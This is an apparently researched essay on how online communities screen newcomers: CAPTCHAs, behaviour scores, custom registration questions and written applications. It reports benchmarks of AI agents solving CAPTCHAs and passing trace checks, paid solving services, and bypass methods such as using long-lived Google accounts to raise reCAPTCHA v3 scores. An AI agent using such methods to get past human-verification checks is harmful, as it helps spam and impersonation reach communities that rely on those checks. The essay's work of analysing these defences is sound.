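The new test used the middle category. To stop an attacker from finding the original picture, the system rotated each face, made it partly transparent, laid it over a face in an unrelated photo, and skewed the whole image. The user then had to name everyone whose face had been added.

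The researchers attacked their own design with three image-matching algorithms and assumed that the attacker had every photo of the victim and the victim's friends. When the image contained three added faces, the best algorithm solved 0.4% of the tests, about the same as the 0.46% expected from guessing one of the six names at random for each face.

The paper also reports that people solved 94.38% of the altered images, but they were Mechanical Turk workers looking at celebrities, and their images had one or two added faces. The 0.4% figure comes from images with three added faces. With two, the best attack succeeded about 2% of the time. So the study does not show that one version of the test was both that secure and that easy. The researchers also still planned to try it with photos of people's actual friends.

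They suggested that Facebook could offer the test to other websites as a personalised CAPTCHA. They argued that a relay would fail because a paid stranger would not know the user's friends or have time to learn their faces. However, a forum using the test would have learned only that the applicant could name the friends of some Facebook account, which has little to do with belonging to the forum. Facebook would also have learned which sites its users visited.

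### Recognition after 2014

The redesign relied on weaknesses in the software of the time, which later improved. NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms, reported "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018. By 2018, at least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. In 2019, NIST reported progress in matching faces across a 90-degree change in viewpoint, a long-standing goal of the field, though poor-quality images still caused difficulty. Facebook could have kept filtering its photos with newer software, but each improvement would have left fewer photos to use. Kim and colleagues had warned that if the pool became too small, an attacker could simply guess.

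General-purpose AI models can now do some of this without being trained on the people involved. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given reference images of a person could tell if that person appeared in new footage. Gemini 3 Flash was right 67.5% of the time with one reference image and 88% with all of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 85%. The recordings for this task followed only six people who lived together, so the figures may not hold for a list of several hundred friends.

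The models were also fairly good with the other clues people had used in 2014. Gemini 3 Flash was right 82% of the time about whether a particular object, rather than a similar one, appeared in a video. It did worse on four-option questions about how people in a scene related to each other, answering 54% correctly.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on connecting the faces, names and personal details of 40 invented people across separate images and documents. About 60% of the widely used models could make these connections, with accuracy of up to 80%. Refusals counted as failures, so the scores partly reflect how willing the models were to answer.

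These experiments did not include the distorted images from 2014, which might still confuse a current model. In the original Facebook test, though, recognising the faces is no longer the hard part. An attacker still has to obtain photos of the victim's friends, so keeping albums really private is probably a better defence than making the pictures harder to recognise.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now has an account recovery check that relies on the user's face instead of their friends. The user records a video of their face, and software compares it with the photos on their profile, as Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains. Meta announced the check in October 2024, three years after it shut down an older face recognition system and deleted the face data of more than a billion people, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover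 accounts, spot fake ads* (2024). At first it did not offer the check in the European Union or the United Kingdom because of local data laws. A forum could not screen newcomers this way because it has no earlier photos of them to compare.

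## CAPTCHAs and the agents that now solve them

The CAPTCHA, the best-known test for new accounts, doesn't test knowledge of the community that uses it. The name dates from 2003 and stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges the answers, whereas a person was the judge in Alan Turing's original test.

Every CAPTCHA depends on a task that people do easily and programs do badly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which designers kept finding such tasks and AI kept learning to do them.

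### Four gaps

The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters because the software that read scanned documents could not read warped text. Neural networks trained on examples of the puzzles learned to read it. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites solvers that read distorted text with success rates above 94%. Designers could not just distort the letters further, because people were already struggling. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that the puzzles were often difficult for people, especially the audio versions, and that non-native English speakers were generally slower.

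CAPTCHAs next relied on people being better than machines at recognising photographs. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 can show a grid of pictures and ask the visitor to pick every one with, for example, a traffic light. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists the attacks that followed. One from 2016 solved about 71% of Google's image puzzles and 83.5% of Facebook's. Another, from 2020, solved 83% of Google's in about 20 seconds each. By 2024, a solver was almost perfect on the 13 kinds of object it had learned, but it could not handle any others.

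The last of these results shows that in 2024 a site could still defeat a specialised solver by asking about tractors instead of buses. General-purpose models have since weakened that defence. In 2025, a solver built on GPT-4o passed 60.7% of puzzles across 26 kinds of CAPTCHA without training on any of them, at a cost of $2.40 per 100. Salman and Bicakci's solver improves with use, and typically learns to recognise a new kind of object after one or two puzzles that contain it.

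Some companies stopped relying on puzzles and began checking visitors' behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing and scores each visit from 0 to 1, based on the visitor's actions and information from the browser. The site sets the passing score, which is 0.5 by default. This approach assumed that a program would not move a mouse or time its actions as a person does. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2019 program that learned human-like mouse movements and passed 97.4% of the time, though in a simplified version of the problem. Another team trained a program against the real scores for months and evaded detection up to 99.6% of the time.

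Other companies made the puzzles more like games. A visitor might have to turn an object to match a picture, drag a jigsaw piece into place, or swap two icons to complete a row. Software that could only label photographs couldn't solve these puzzles, because the solver had to understand an instruction, keep track of what had changed, and act on the page several times. AI agents can do all of this to some degree, and most of the recent research measures how well.

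### Paying somebody to solve it

An operator who can hire a person can get around all of these gaps by relaying the puzzles to that person. This works for any puzzle a person can solve, however hard it is for software.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the services that had grown up to do this, which resold both automated solving and the work of people answering in real time. They argued that CAPTCHAs could increasingly be judged "in purely economic terms". Suppose an account is worth *v* to the operator, each attempt costs *c*, and a share *q* of attempts succeed. The operator makes money if

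*v* > *c* / *q*

At $1 per 1,000 attempts, all of them successful, solving a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, so CAPTCHAs deter only operators who expect to earn less than that from an account. That probably still includes some people who post junk links on thousands of sites, but it would not include someone who wants a lasting presence in one forum.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs still had some use. Their conclusion, quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post on the study, calls them a "low-impact mechanism that adds friction to the attacker's business model". By raising the attacker's costs a little, CAPTCHAs let a site use its more intrusive checks on fewer people. Krebs on Security (2012) predicted that CAPTCHAs would fail to prevent automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Attackers did not need a specialist solving service,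 since *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* reports that Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Toomim and colleagues found strangers for their guessing test, was more effective.

CAPTCHA-solving services are still in business. Ousat and colleagues bought answers from seven of them, at prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000. They set up their own login pages, protected by four common CAPTCHA products, and tested each service 100 times on each kind of CAPTCHA it offered to solve. They counted an answer as a success only if the company that made the CAPTCHA accepted it.

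| Check | Services offering it | Answers accepted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 (image puzzles if needed) | 7 | 100% | about 50 seconds |
| Cloudflare Turnstile (background check of the browser) | 6 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy image puzzles | 2 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard image puzzles | 2 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (score only) | 7 | 0–63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

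The response times give some idea of who or what was answering. Some services returned answers in 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests software. Others took 40 seconds or more, which fits a person or a real browser. The customer sends the same request either way and doesn't need to know who or what answers it.

The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, probably because a bought answer comes without the browsing history that the score depends on. The seven services averaged 23% success, but three of them never succeeded, and an operator would use the best one. That service succeeded 63% of the time and charged at most $3 per 1,000 answers, so each accepted answer cost less than half a cent.

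### What a behaviour score measures

Much of the web now relies more on scores than on puzzles. Ousat and colleagues checked the front pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found one of the four products on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors, and a quarter used v2. The real numbers are higher, because sites often put these checks on sign-up pages instead.

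To find out what affects the score, the researchers tested the same AI agents with different browser setups. reCAPTCHA v3 scored the agents 0.1 and refused them when they used an ordinary automated browser, a private window or a newly created Google account. When they used a Google account with a long history of normal use, the same agents got through in at least 18 of 20 attempts. In the remaining attempts, the agent failed to finish the login form.

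Four agents that type and click in quite different ways all showed this pattern. The choice of language model did not affect the score either. In a further test with four models, including GPT-4o mini, which was small and already old by then, every completed login scored at least 0.9.

In these tests, the score mainly reflected the account's history. It was evidence that somebody had once used the account normally, but not that a person was using it now. An operator also needs to obtain such an account only once to use it for many attempts. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying the result to a particular device, so that an attacker cannot move it to another, and advise sites to treat a solved CAPTCHA as weak evidence.

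The study used only the researchers' own pages and one desktop browser, and Google can change its scoring at any time. No people took part, so the study gives a kind of false acceptance rate but no false rejection rate. A person who browses in a private window might also get a low score, but these results don't show how often that happens.

Many ready-made agents never got in. Manus, a commercial agent, failed all 20 attempts at every check. Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, declined to fill in the login forms because it treated this as bypassing a security measure. Such a policy prevents casual misuse, but an operator whose agent refuses can switch to another product.

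### How quickly agents caught up on puzzles

In May 2025, agents were still far behind people at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) covers 225 interactive puzzles of 20 kinds. It leaves out distorted text and simple image recognition because ordinary software could already solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25%.

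The scores are imprecise because each agent went through the 20 kinds of puzzle only once. Nearly all the scores are multiples of five, so one lucky or unlucky puzzle could apparently change a score by five points. Still, a gap of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance.

Part of the gap closed within a year. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on some of the same kinds of puzzle. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal, and 80–90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two pictures to complete a line.

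*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) presents a more demanding benchmark with ten kinds of puzzle. The researchers could separately add distracting page content around the puzzle, make the puzzle itself harder, or check the action trace (the record of clicks and drags that led to the answer) as well as the answer. The table shows the success rates of the three strongest models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
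|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, ten kinds of puzzle | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page, same ten kinds | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Eight kinds, answer only | 88.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Same eight kinds, answer and trace | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The trace check tested whether the agent had operated the puzzle, whether its clicks and drags were plausible, and whether each change on the page followed the rules. It affected Claude Opus 4.6 by far the most. On slider puzzles, for example, the model found the right position 98% of the time but passed only 10% of the time when its movement also had to look plausible.

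This suggested that sites could keep their puzzles and get partial protection by looking more closely at how visitors solved them. An operator who succeeds 45% of the time still has an 83% chance of getting in within three independent attempts. The paper's main results also include no score for people, so they don't show how many genuine visitors the trace check would turn away.

Newer versions have since replaced all three models, and trace checks now protect less. By October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had reported success rates of 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 on nine kinds of trace-checked puzzle. The tests used cluttered pages and harder versions of the puzzles where available. The researchers had written control software for solving these puzzles, but much of the improvement came from the models. With the same ordinary agent software,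 GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%.

In a closer look at 90 puzzles, GPT-5.5 with the ordinary software still failed the trace check on 13 that it had answered correctly. The benchmark records only certain signals, so a commercial detector might catch more.

### Which puzzles are still hard

AI's success rate on CAPTCHAs depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 70.0% of the puzzles on clean pages in June's benchmark but 49.4% of those in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' *CaptchaArena* (2026), published in September. *CaptchaArena* reused the 20 kinds of puzzle from Open CaptchaWorld, with 200 new examples of each for testing. Two people who tried these puzzles solved 94.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

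A much smaller model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, did best after the researchers trained it on thousands of other puzzles of the same kinds. The training raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Much of the original problem was procedural, because before this training the model submitted an answer to only about a fifth of the puzzles. A slightly earlier version of the trained model solved 86% when given five attempts at each puzzle.

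The gap was 22 points on these puzzles, compared with 53 on similar ones in May 2025. The comparison is rough because, unlike the 2025 agents, this model had been trained on such puzzles. The training also carried over poorly to other sets. The model solved 51% of the original Open CaptchaWorld puzzles and 20% of another collection. A site with an unusual puzzle would therefore still have some protection until somebody trained a model on it.

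The average hides large differences between kinds of puzzle. In late 2025, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 of the same kinds. The models could usually recognise what was in a picture, but they had trouble pointing to an exact place, keeping several objects in order, and counting. The researchers named five kinds as consistently hard. This is how the best models in the main comparison in *CaptchaArena* did on those five the following September:

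| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Click several icons in order | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Place a dot at an exact point | 88.5% | 100% |
| Click inside the right area | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up the dice in a picture | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Select the right squares in a grid | 12.5% | 73.5% |

The table is not an exact before-and-after comparison, because the studies used different examples and gave the models different ways to respond. But two of the five CAPTCHAs no longer look like much of an obstacle to models. The two that are hardest for models are also the hardest for people. A site that used the grid puzzle and allowed one attempt would turn away about a quarter of its human visitors.

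Some puzzles barely distinguish people from AI agents. On one image recognition task, people solved 65.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 64.0%. A site that relied on a single attempt at this task would refuse about a third of the people and admit nearly two-thirds of the agents. On a task about finding the unusual items in a set, the trained model did slightly better than people, solving 85.7% to their 83.5%.

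### Can designers find another gap?

The case for new CAPTCHA designs is that agents have weaknesses that older puzzles did not exploit. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can break a puzzle like Bingo into small steps and check them one at a time. It reads the grid, tries the possible swaps and clicks twice. In February 2026 they proposed 27 kinds of puzzle that are harder to break down this way. The solver might have to count holes in an object, notice a shape that appears only when dots move, or assemble a jigsaw whose picture keeps changing.

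People solved 98.8% of these puzzles, in about 31 seconds each. The best agent, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Letting a model think for longer helped only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% with minimal reasoning and 3.2% with the most. Some models took 16 to 77 minutes to attempt a single complex puzzle.

The *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* project website lists the cost of the GPT-5.2 agent as $6.02 per puzzle. At a success rate of 5.9%, each solved puzzle would cost about $102, which few operators would pay for a forum account.

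However, the researchers chose the puzzles in a way that made low scores likely. They tried each candidate design on Gemini 3 Flash and dropped it if the model solved 30% or more of the examples. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means the results partly reflect the weaknesses of models from late 2025. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 on only 135 of the 519 puzzles because of the cost, so its 5.9% score comes from eight correct answers.

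An agent that solves only a few percent of puzzles overall can still do well on one kind. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0% overall but three of the five ordinary jigsaws it attempted. If a site served all 27 kinds at random and let visitors ask for another puzzle, an operator could keep asking until a jigsaw appeared.

None of the later studies described here repeated the test with newer models, so it is not known whether this gap has lasted. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from a related design, which hides a word, an object or a walking figure among moving dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but a person watching the video sees the shape because its dots move together. The solver then picks one of six answers.

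In tests published in September 2026, people were right 99.6% of the time and the best agent 16.8%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The agents included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer than the models in the February study, so agents still had trouble with motion several months later. But the same three models had also failed most of the trace checks in June, and their successors did much better on those checks. Zhang and colleagues write that their aim is "not to claim permanent machine incapability".

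A site could cut the chance of passing by guesswork from about 17% to about 0.5% by requiring three correct answers in a row. Based on the published figure, nearly 99% of people would still pass.

*DualMirage*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, draws shapes whose outlines are optical illusions. People solved these CAPTCHAs 95.8% of the time, and the illusions blocked up to 100% of agents. *DualMirage* also changes the image in ways that people can't see but that lead some models to give a characteristic wrong answer. This identified the model 58.8% of the time when the designers had access to its internal workings and 21.9% when they did not. Identifying an agent could be more useful to a moderator than refusing it, because the operator might not realise what gave it away. However, at the 21.9% rate, most agents would not be identified.

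Existing puzzles can sometimes be fixed too. The best models solved the animal-selection puzzle more than 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues changed it to also require counting and precise pointing, the success rate fell to 0%. Models improved quickly at pointing over the following months, so that result may already be out of date.

The record so far suggests that a new puzzle can work well against agents for months, and perhaps longer if few people have a reason to attack it. Designers can also generate unlimited fresh examples, which stops a solver from memorising the answers. But a supply of automatically marked puzzles can also be used to train a solver, as *CaptchaArena* did with its small model.

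If no agent could solve a puzzle, an operator could still relay it to a human worker. If people need 31 seconds for each of the February puzzles, one worker could solve about 116 in an hour. At an assumed wage of $2 an hour, each solution would cost less than two cents. The operator would have no reason to spend $102 on an agent, and the new design would have raised the price of an account from a fraction of a cent to a cent or two.

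## Registration questions on forums and wikis

Many forums and wikis ask newcomers a question written by the site, either instead of a CAPTCHA or in addition to one. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many smaller wikis, has a module for this called QuestyCaptcha. According to MediaWiki's *Extension:ConfirmEdit*, the administrator enters one or more questions with their accepted answers, and the module shows each visitor one question at random. It ignores capitalization and can accept several answers to the same question, such as "5" and "five". By default, the check appears when someone creates an account or adds a link to a page. Forum packages have similar features, such as the one described in XenForo's *CAPTCHA*, which makes newcomers answer the administrator's questions before registering.

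The MediaWiki documentation rates how well each kind of check stops spam: "low" for simple sums and distorted letters, "medium to low" for Google's reCAPTCHA, and "Very high, until cracked" for custom questions. The page gives no measurements to support these ratings, but administrators' experiences mostly fit them, including that custom questions become less effective once cracked.

### Why custom questions stopped scripts

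A program that defeats a popular CAPTCHA works on every site that uses it, while the answer to a custom question works on only one. The developers of MoinMoin, another wiki package, made this argument when they added text questions in 2007. They accepted that spammers could share lists of answers, but pointed out that if questions were site-specific, somebody would have to compile a list for every site. They cited a wiki for the Dovecot mail server, which had a single, extremely simple question and apparently no spam in three months.

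*Attack of spambots*, a thread on the forum of the game engine Panda3D, describes a CAPTCHA that a member wrote for the forum and that was "100% effective" as long as no other site used it. After the member published it, other sites adopted it, which gave spammers a reason to write code against it. The puzzle was always simple, so its protection seems to have come from being used on only one site.

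A custom question can also fail without spreading to other sites, if somebody finds the answer. *Stopping MediaWiki Spam with Dynamic Questy Captchas* (2013), by the administrator of WikiApiary, a website about wikis, describes one such case. The site first asked "What is the name of this website?", and spammers soon got past it. The administrator replaced it with three questions whose answers kept changing: the day of the week in Greenwich, the hour there, and one character from a random string of eight. Spam registrations fell almost to zero. According to a later note on the page, some spammers have defeated this method too. MediaWiki now warns administrators not to copy those questions exactly. It also advises them never to reuse an old question, because spambots store the answers permanently.

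Some of the spammers were people. An administrator of a local English site wrote on the website of the publishing software Drupal that people in Russia and the Far East had registered by answering a simple text question. The administrator switched to a question about something that everyone living in the area would know.

### A question that needs the right computer

Arch Linux is a version of the Linux operating system for people who are comfortable setting up a computer by typing commands. Its forum asks newcomers to run one. eyebrowz (2026), in *Strange new World*, quoted the version in use that January, which asked for the output of:

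`date -u +%V$(uname)|sha1sum|sed 's/\W//g'`

The command works in three steps:

1. It joins the number of the current week to the name of the operating system's core. On 27 January 2026, a Linux computer would have produced "05Linux".
2. It turns that text into a hash, a string of letters and digits that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
3. It removes spaces and punctuation, leaving the answer to paste into the form.

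The forum's software can do the same calculation and compare the results. The answer changes every week, and the forum sometimes changes the type of hash too.

archkid420 (2012), in *Arch forum registration question*, asked what an earlier version of the command was for. Pierre, an Arch developer, replied that the main problem was people paid a few cents a day to get through such checks. Earlier questions, such as "Who created Arch Linux", had failed quickly because these workers could use Google or Wikipedia. The command was harder for them because they needed a Linux computer or had to know how to imitate one. Another member, Xyne, thought it would be easy to write a bot that read the page and produced the answer, and that the check worked only because nobody had targeted the forum.

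The Arch forum's entry question seems to have kept working for some time. In 2014, a moderator wrote that it did a "remarkable job" of keeping out bots and also stopped most spammers. The moderator was replying to clh, whom the question had almost kept out. In *A humble suggestion for registering to post in the forum*, clh (2014) described having only a Mac at home and being unable to start the Arch installation disk. The forum was the obvious place to ask for help, but its entry question assumed that applicants already had Linux running. clh got in after finding a post that explained how to replace the Mac's system name with "Linux".

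Swem (2015) had the same problem and filed a bug report, *Forum Question Preventing Valid registration*, writing that the question "looks like something only a bot could figure out". A maintainer closed the report 14 minutes later, explaining that the question was a terminal command.

Swem's complaint describes the current situation fairly well. AI agents that can run commands often do so on Linux, so many could paste in the question and copy the answer. A person who has never opened a terminal is more likely to get stuck. The check also does not show that the applicant uses Arch, since eyebrowz passed it on Linux Mint.

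### The same community's wiki

Arch's wiki also had a registration question about Arch, but it was much less effective. Klinkovský (2016) reported in *Countermeasures against spam wave needed* that spammers were creating accounts every few minutes in January. The administrators tried questions even more specific to Arch, but these failed too. They suspended registration in February and again after another wave of spam in May, when Klinkovský wrote that the check had "zero effect even with very site-specific questions".

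One likely reason is that the wiki's question had a fixed answer, which was the output of a command that printed the version of Arch's package manager in coded form. Once somebody had run the command, any number of bots could reuse the result, whereas the forum's answer would have expired within a week. This was not a controlled comparison, though, because the two sites used different software and spammers may have had more to gain from the wiki.

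Vladimir Panteleev, who ran a wiki for the programming language D, explained in the discussion how a spammer might have got the answer without visiting the Arch site. One forum-spamming program, XRumer, came with a database of 170,000 questions and answers. Spammers could also relay a question to a paid worker, or show it to visitors on an unrelated website as if it were that site's own CAPTCHA. A visitor who happened to use Arch might answer it without knowing what the answer was for.

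Panteleev first tried a fixed set of questions on the D wiki, but it didn't work well. With 100 questions in rotation, a spammer who knew only one answer would still succeed on 1% of attempts, so a bot network making 10,000 attempts a day would get about 100 accounts. Panteleev then wrote a program that generated new questions about the D programming language, and after some adjustments the spam stopped. Some of the questions were removed because people complained that they might scare off beginners.

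In 2016, Arch's wiki installed a filter that examines edits and can limit how much new accounts do. It also kept a registration question, which users answer by running a command shown on the wiki's *Create account* page. The command replaces every number in the package manager's version text with the number of the current month, so a stolen answer stops working when the month ends.

### What administrators advise now

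In *Avoid Spam from Bots and AI Agents*, De Dauw (2025) gives advice from Professional Wiki, a company that hosts wikis. The advice is to avoid questions that a chatbot can answer without further context, such as general knowledge, sums, and puzzles like finding the third character of a word. A bot with a clock could also answer all three of WikiApiary's changing questions. De Dauw recommends asking about the wiki itself, for example the five-digit locomotive number in its homepage picture. The bot would have to find the picture and read the number. De Dauw acknowledges that AI models can do this, but found in October 2025 that such questions were enough to stop the spambots then in circulation.

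De Dauw also recommends using a single question and replacing it when it fails. The developers of MoinMoin had heard instead that a site needed many questions to be safe. Panteleev's arithmetic supports De Dauw, because each extra question is another that a bot might be able to answer, and an administrator with several questions can't easily tell which one has leaked.

A question also has to be built into the sign-up system, not just shown on the page. In *Registration challenge to stop spam registrations*, Stephen asked for a simple questionnaire on a Discourse forum that had become invitation-only because of a heavy attack. Someone replied that the bots might be sending their registrations straight to the server and would never see the question.

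Administrators report that the posts that get through can sound like the community's own. In *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, another Discourse discussion, one administrator described posts that used words found only on that forum and could fool an inexperienced support engineer. Another looked for first posts that mentioned nothing specific about the writer's connection to the subject. Finding one was only enough to start an investigation, which involved slow manual checks of email and network addresses.

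### Four properties of a question

Four properties help to explain why some questions lasted longer than others. Each one matters against a different method of attack:

- whether the answer is public or private, which determines if a bot can look it up;
- whether it is fixed or changing, which determines how long a bot can reuse it;
- whether it is one of few possible answers or many, which determines if a bot can guess it;
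- whether it is a fact or an experience. Software can check a fact against a stored answer, but a person usually has to judge an account of an experience.

| Question | Public? | Changes? | Possible answers | Fact or experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the name of this website? | Yes | No | One obvious answer | Fact |
| What day is it in Greenwich? | Yes | Daily | 7 | Fact |
| What does this command print? (Arch forum) | Yes, to anyone who can run it | Weekly | Too many to guess | Fact |
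| What number is on the locomotive? | Yes | When someone changes the picture | Up to 100,000 | Fact |
| What went wrong in your last repair? | No | With each applicant | Unlimited | Experience |

WikiApiary's questions changed often but were easy to guess. The answer was always one of seven days, 24 hours, or the 16 characters that could appear in the random string. A bot that recognised the question and guessed at random among its possible answers would have passed about 8% of the time. The questions still worked for a while, presumably because no spammer had written such a bot.

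### One agent, four questions

If an AI agent applied to join the forum for people who restore old radios, the forum might first ask what its members restore. The agent could answer by reading the name of the site. Almost any person who wanted to join could answer too, apart from some who read little English. The question would stop a script only until somebody added "radios" to a database of answers.

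A forum might ask a harder question, such as which part the original poster replaced first in a well-known 2019 thread. If the archive is public, finding and reading the thread is routine for current agents. Experienced restorers who are new to the forum would also have to search for it, because knowing about radios doesn't tell them what one person did in 2019. Slower readers and less patient people might give up. The question therefore tests willingness to search, which wouldn't screen out an agent.

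Suppose the forum instead asks about last week's running joke in a members-only thread. An agent couldn't find the answer by searching, so it would need a member to leak it or an account that already had access to the thread. For a public forum, the main difficulty with private knowledge is that real newcomers don't have it either, so nearly all of them would fail. Only existing members and their friends could pass, and the forum could get the same result by handing out invitations.

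Finally, the forum could ask applicants to describe a radio they have worked on and something that went wrong. This question has no stored answer to copy, but an agent can read a few repair threads and invent a plausible fault, and a moderator then has to decide whether to believe it. Beginners who have just inherited their first radio would have nothing to describe, and a real restorer who wrote two dull sentences might seem less convincing than the agent. The next section covers free-text applications of this kind.

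The agent can research the same two questions that a newcomer could reasonably research. A radio forum could try to find something in between, such as something restorers learn by handling the equipment and rarely write down. A smell or the feel of a worn switch might qualify, but the answers would be hard to mark automatically.

### How well agents find obscure facts

There seems to be no published study of how many AI agents get past real communities' entry questions. The 2008 study of guard questions measured guesses by human strangers. The nearest recent work may be *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, in which Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked four models to define queer slang, sometimes with an example sentence for context. This tests shibboleths more than entry questions, and the 1,024 sentences came from Urban Dictionary, a public website that explains slang.

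There is more evidence on how well AI agents find obscure facts in general. BrowseComp, a widely used test, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. OpenRouter reports that Claude Opus 5 answered 89.0% correctly in August 2026, and Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a score of 90.8% for the same model in July.

These scores overstate how well agents search, because models already know some of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts without web access. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions that depended on little-known events from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search. The 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% when they could search, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People using only web search solved 31%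 of the new questions and had to try for at least two hours before giving up.

Regularly changing a forum's registration question would probably stop a model from answering from memory, but not from searching for the answer. On recent facts, most of the agents tested did about as well as people or better.

The most difficult of these tests, from October, is *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), which has 423 questions in 13 languages, many of which depend on videos, scanned documents or maps. One question requires an agent to find a YouTube video in which someone playing a truck-driving game criticises the pavement in a particular street, locate the real street, identify a bank there, and look up a figure in the bank's 2010 report.

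The best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash with its built-in search, answered 31.7% of the questions correctly and took an average of about 18 minutes on each. For 58% of the questions, none of the five models tested with built-in search gave a correct answer. On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers who were not allowed to use AI did only slightly better than Gemini, answering 15 correctly compared with its 13. Their median time per attempt was about 55 minutes.

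The 31.7% comes from questions that researchers made as hard as they could, so it doesn't show that an obscure forum question would keep out two-thirds of agents. No forum could expect newcomers to spend an hour on a question, and if most people can find the answer in two minutes on a public page, an agent probably can too. Agents had particular trouble with questions that depended on images and graphs, so asking about a detail in a picture may still help a little. It would also exclude people who can't see the picture but could answer a text question with a screen reader.

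Neither new test covers private knowledge such as a community's running joke. Aji and colleagues left out anything that required a login, a payment or membership of a private group. The results therefore cover only public facts. Whether an agent could learn a private fact depends on whether someone who knows it is willing to share it.

### Too small to be worth the trouble

The best argument for custom questions is that they don't have to be unbeatable. Panteleev argued that most spammers want to reach as many sites as possible and won't adapt their software to a single site. A small forum is safe from them if getting in takes more work than the potential earnings justify.

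Suppose it costs *F* to work out how to pass a site's question, and the operator can then open *n* accounts worth *v* each before the administrator changes it. Ignoring other costs, the attack is worthwhile only if

*n* × *v* > *F*

If a spammer expects to open 200 accounts worth half a cent each, the site is worth $1 to them. Paying a programmer for an hour to write code to answer that site's questions would lose money. But if the answer is fixed, a worker paid $2 an hour who finds it in two minutes costs about seven cents, so the attack is profitable. This fits what happened on the D wiki, where generated questions kept spammers out, and on Arch's wiki, where a fixed answer did not.

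AI agents reduce *F*. Steel.dev gives a typical price for Claude Opus 5 of $10 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If an agent used 10,000 tokens to read a forum's homepage and answer its question, that would cost ten cents, and a smaller model would be cheaper. Ten cents is about the worker's wage, so agents change little for fixed questions. They make a larger difference when the questions change, because an agent could answer the new question each week or write the site-specific program that Panteleev thought no spammer would bother to write.

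Even so, ten cents is 100 times the price of a CAPTCHA solution at $1 per 1,000. If every applicant got a different question that needed an agent's attention, an operator whose accounts were worth half a cent each would lose money on every one. A small forum that changes its question often is probably still a poor target for bulk spam. De Dauw's experience in 2025 supports this, though it is one company's report and more than a year old.

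Custom registration questions protect sites partly because spammers have easier sites to attack. In the past, a spammer needed a new answer or new code for each question, so beating one site didn't help with the next. An agent that can read and answer one site's question can usually do the same on thousands of others. If sellers of spam software build such agents into their products, many small sites could lose this protection at about the same time, even if nobody targets them individually.

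The argument also applies only to people who target the forum as one of thousands. Someone who wants to sell fake vintage parts to radio restorers might make several hundred dollars from a single trusted account, so they would be willing to pay ten cents for the answer.

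## Written applications on a small Mastodon server

A community can ask applicants to write something about themselves and have a moderator read it, instead of checking an answer against a stored one. Many servers do this on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter made up of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow each other. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) explain in *Labour pains* that some servers admit people by invitation only and a few, usually large ones, admit anybody. Others have an approval queue, where a moderator accepts or refuses each application before the account opens. A Uruguayan server introduced one when users were leaving Twitter in late 2022, to make sure newcomers spoke Spanish.

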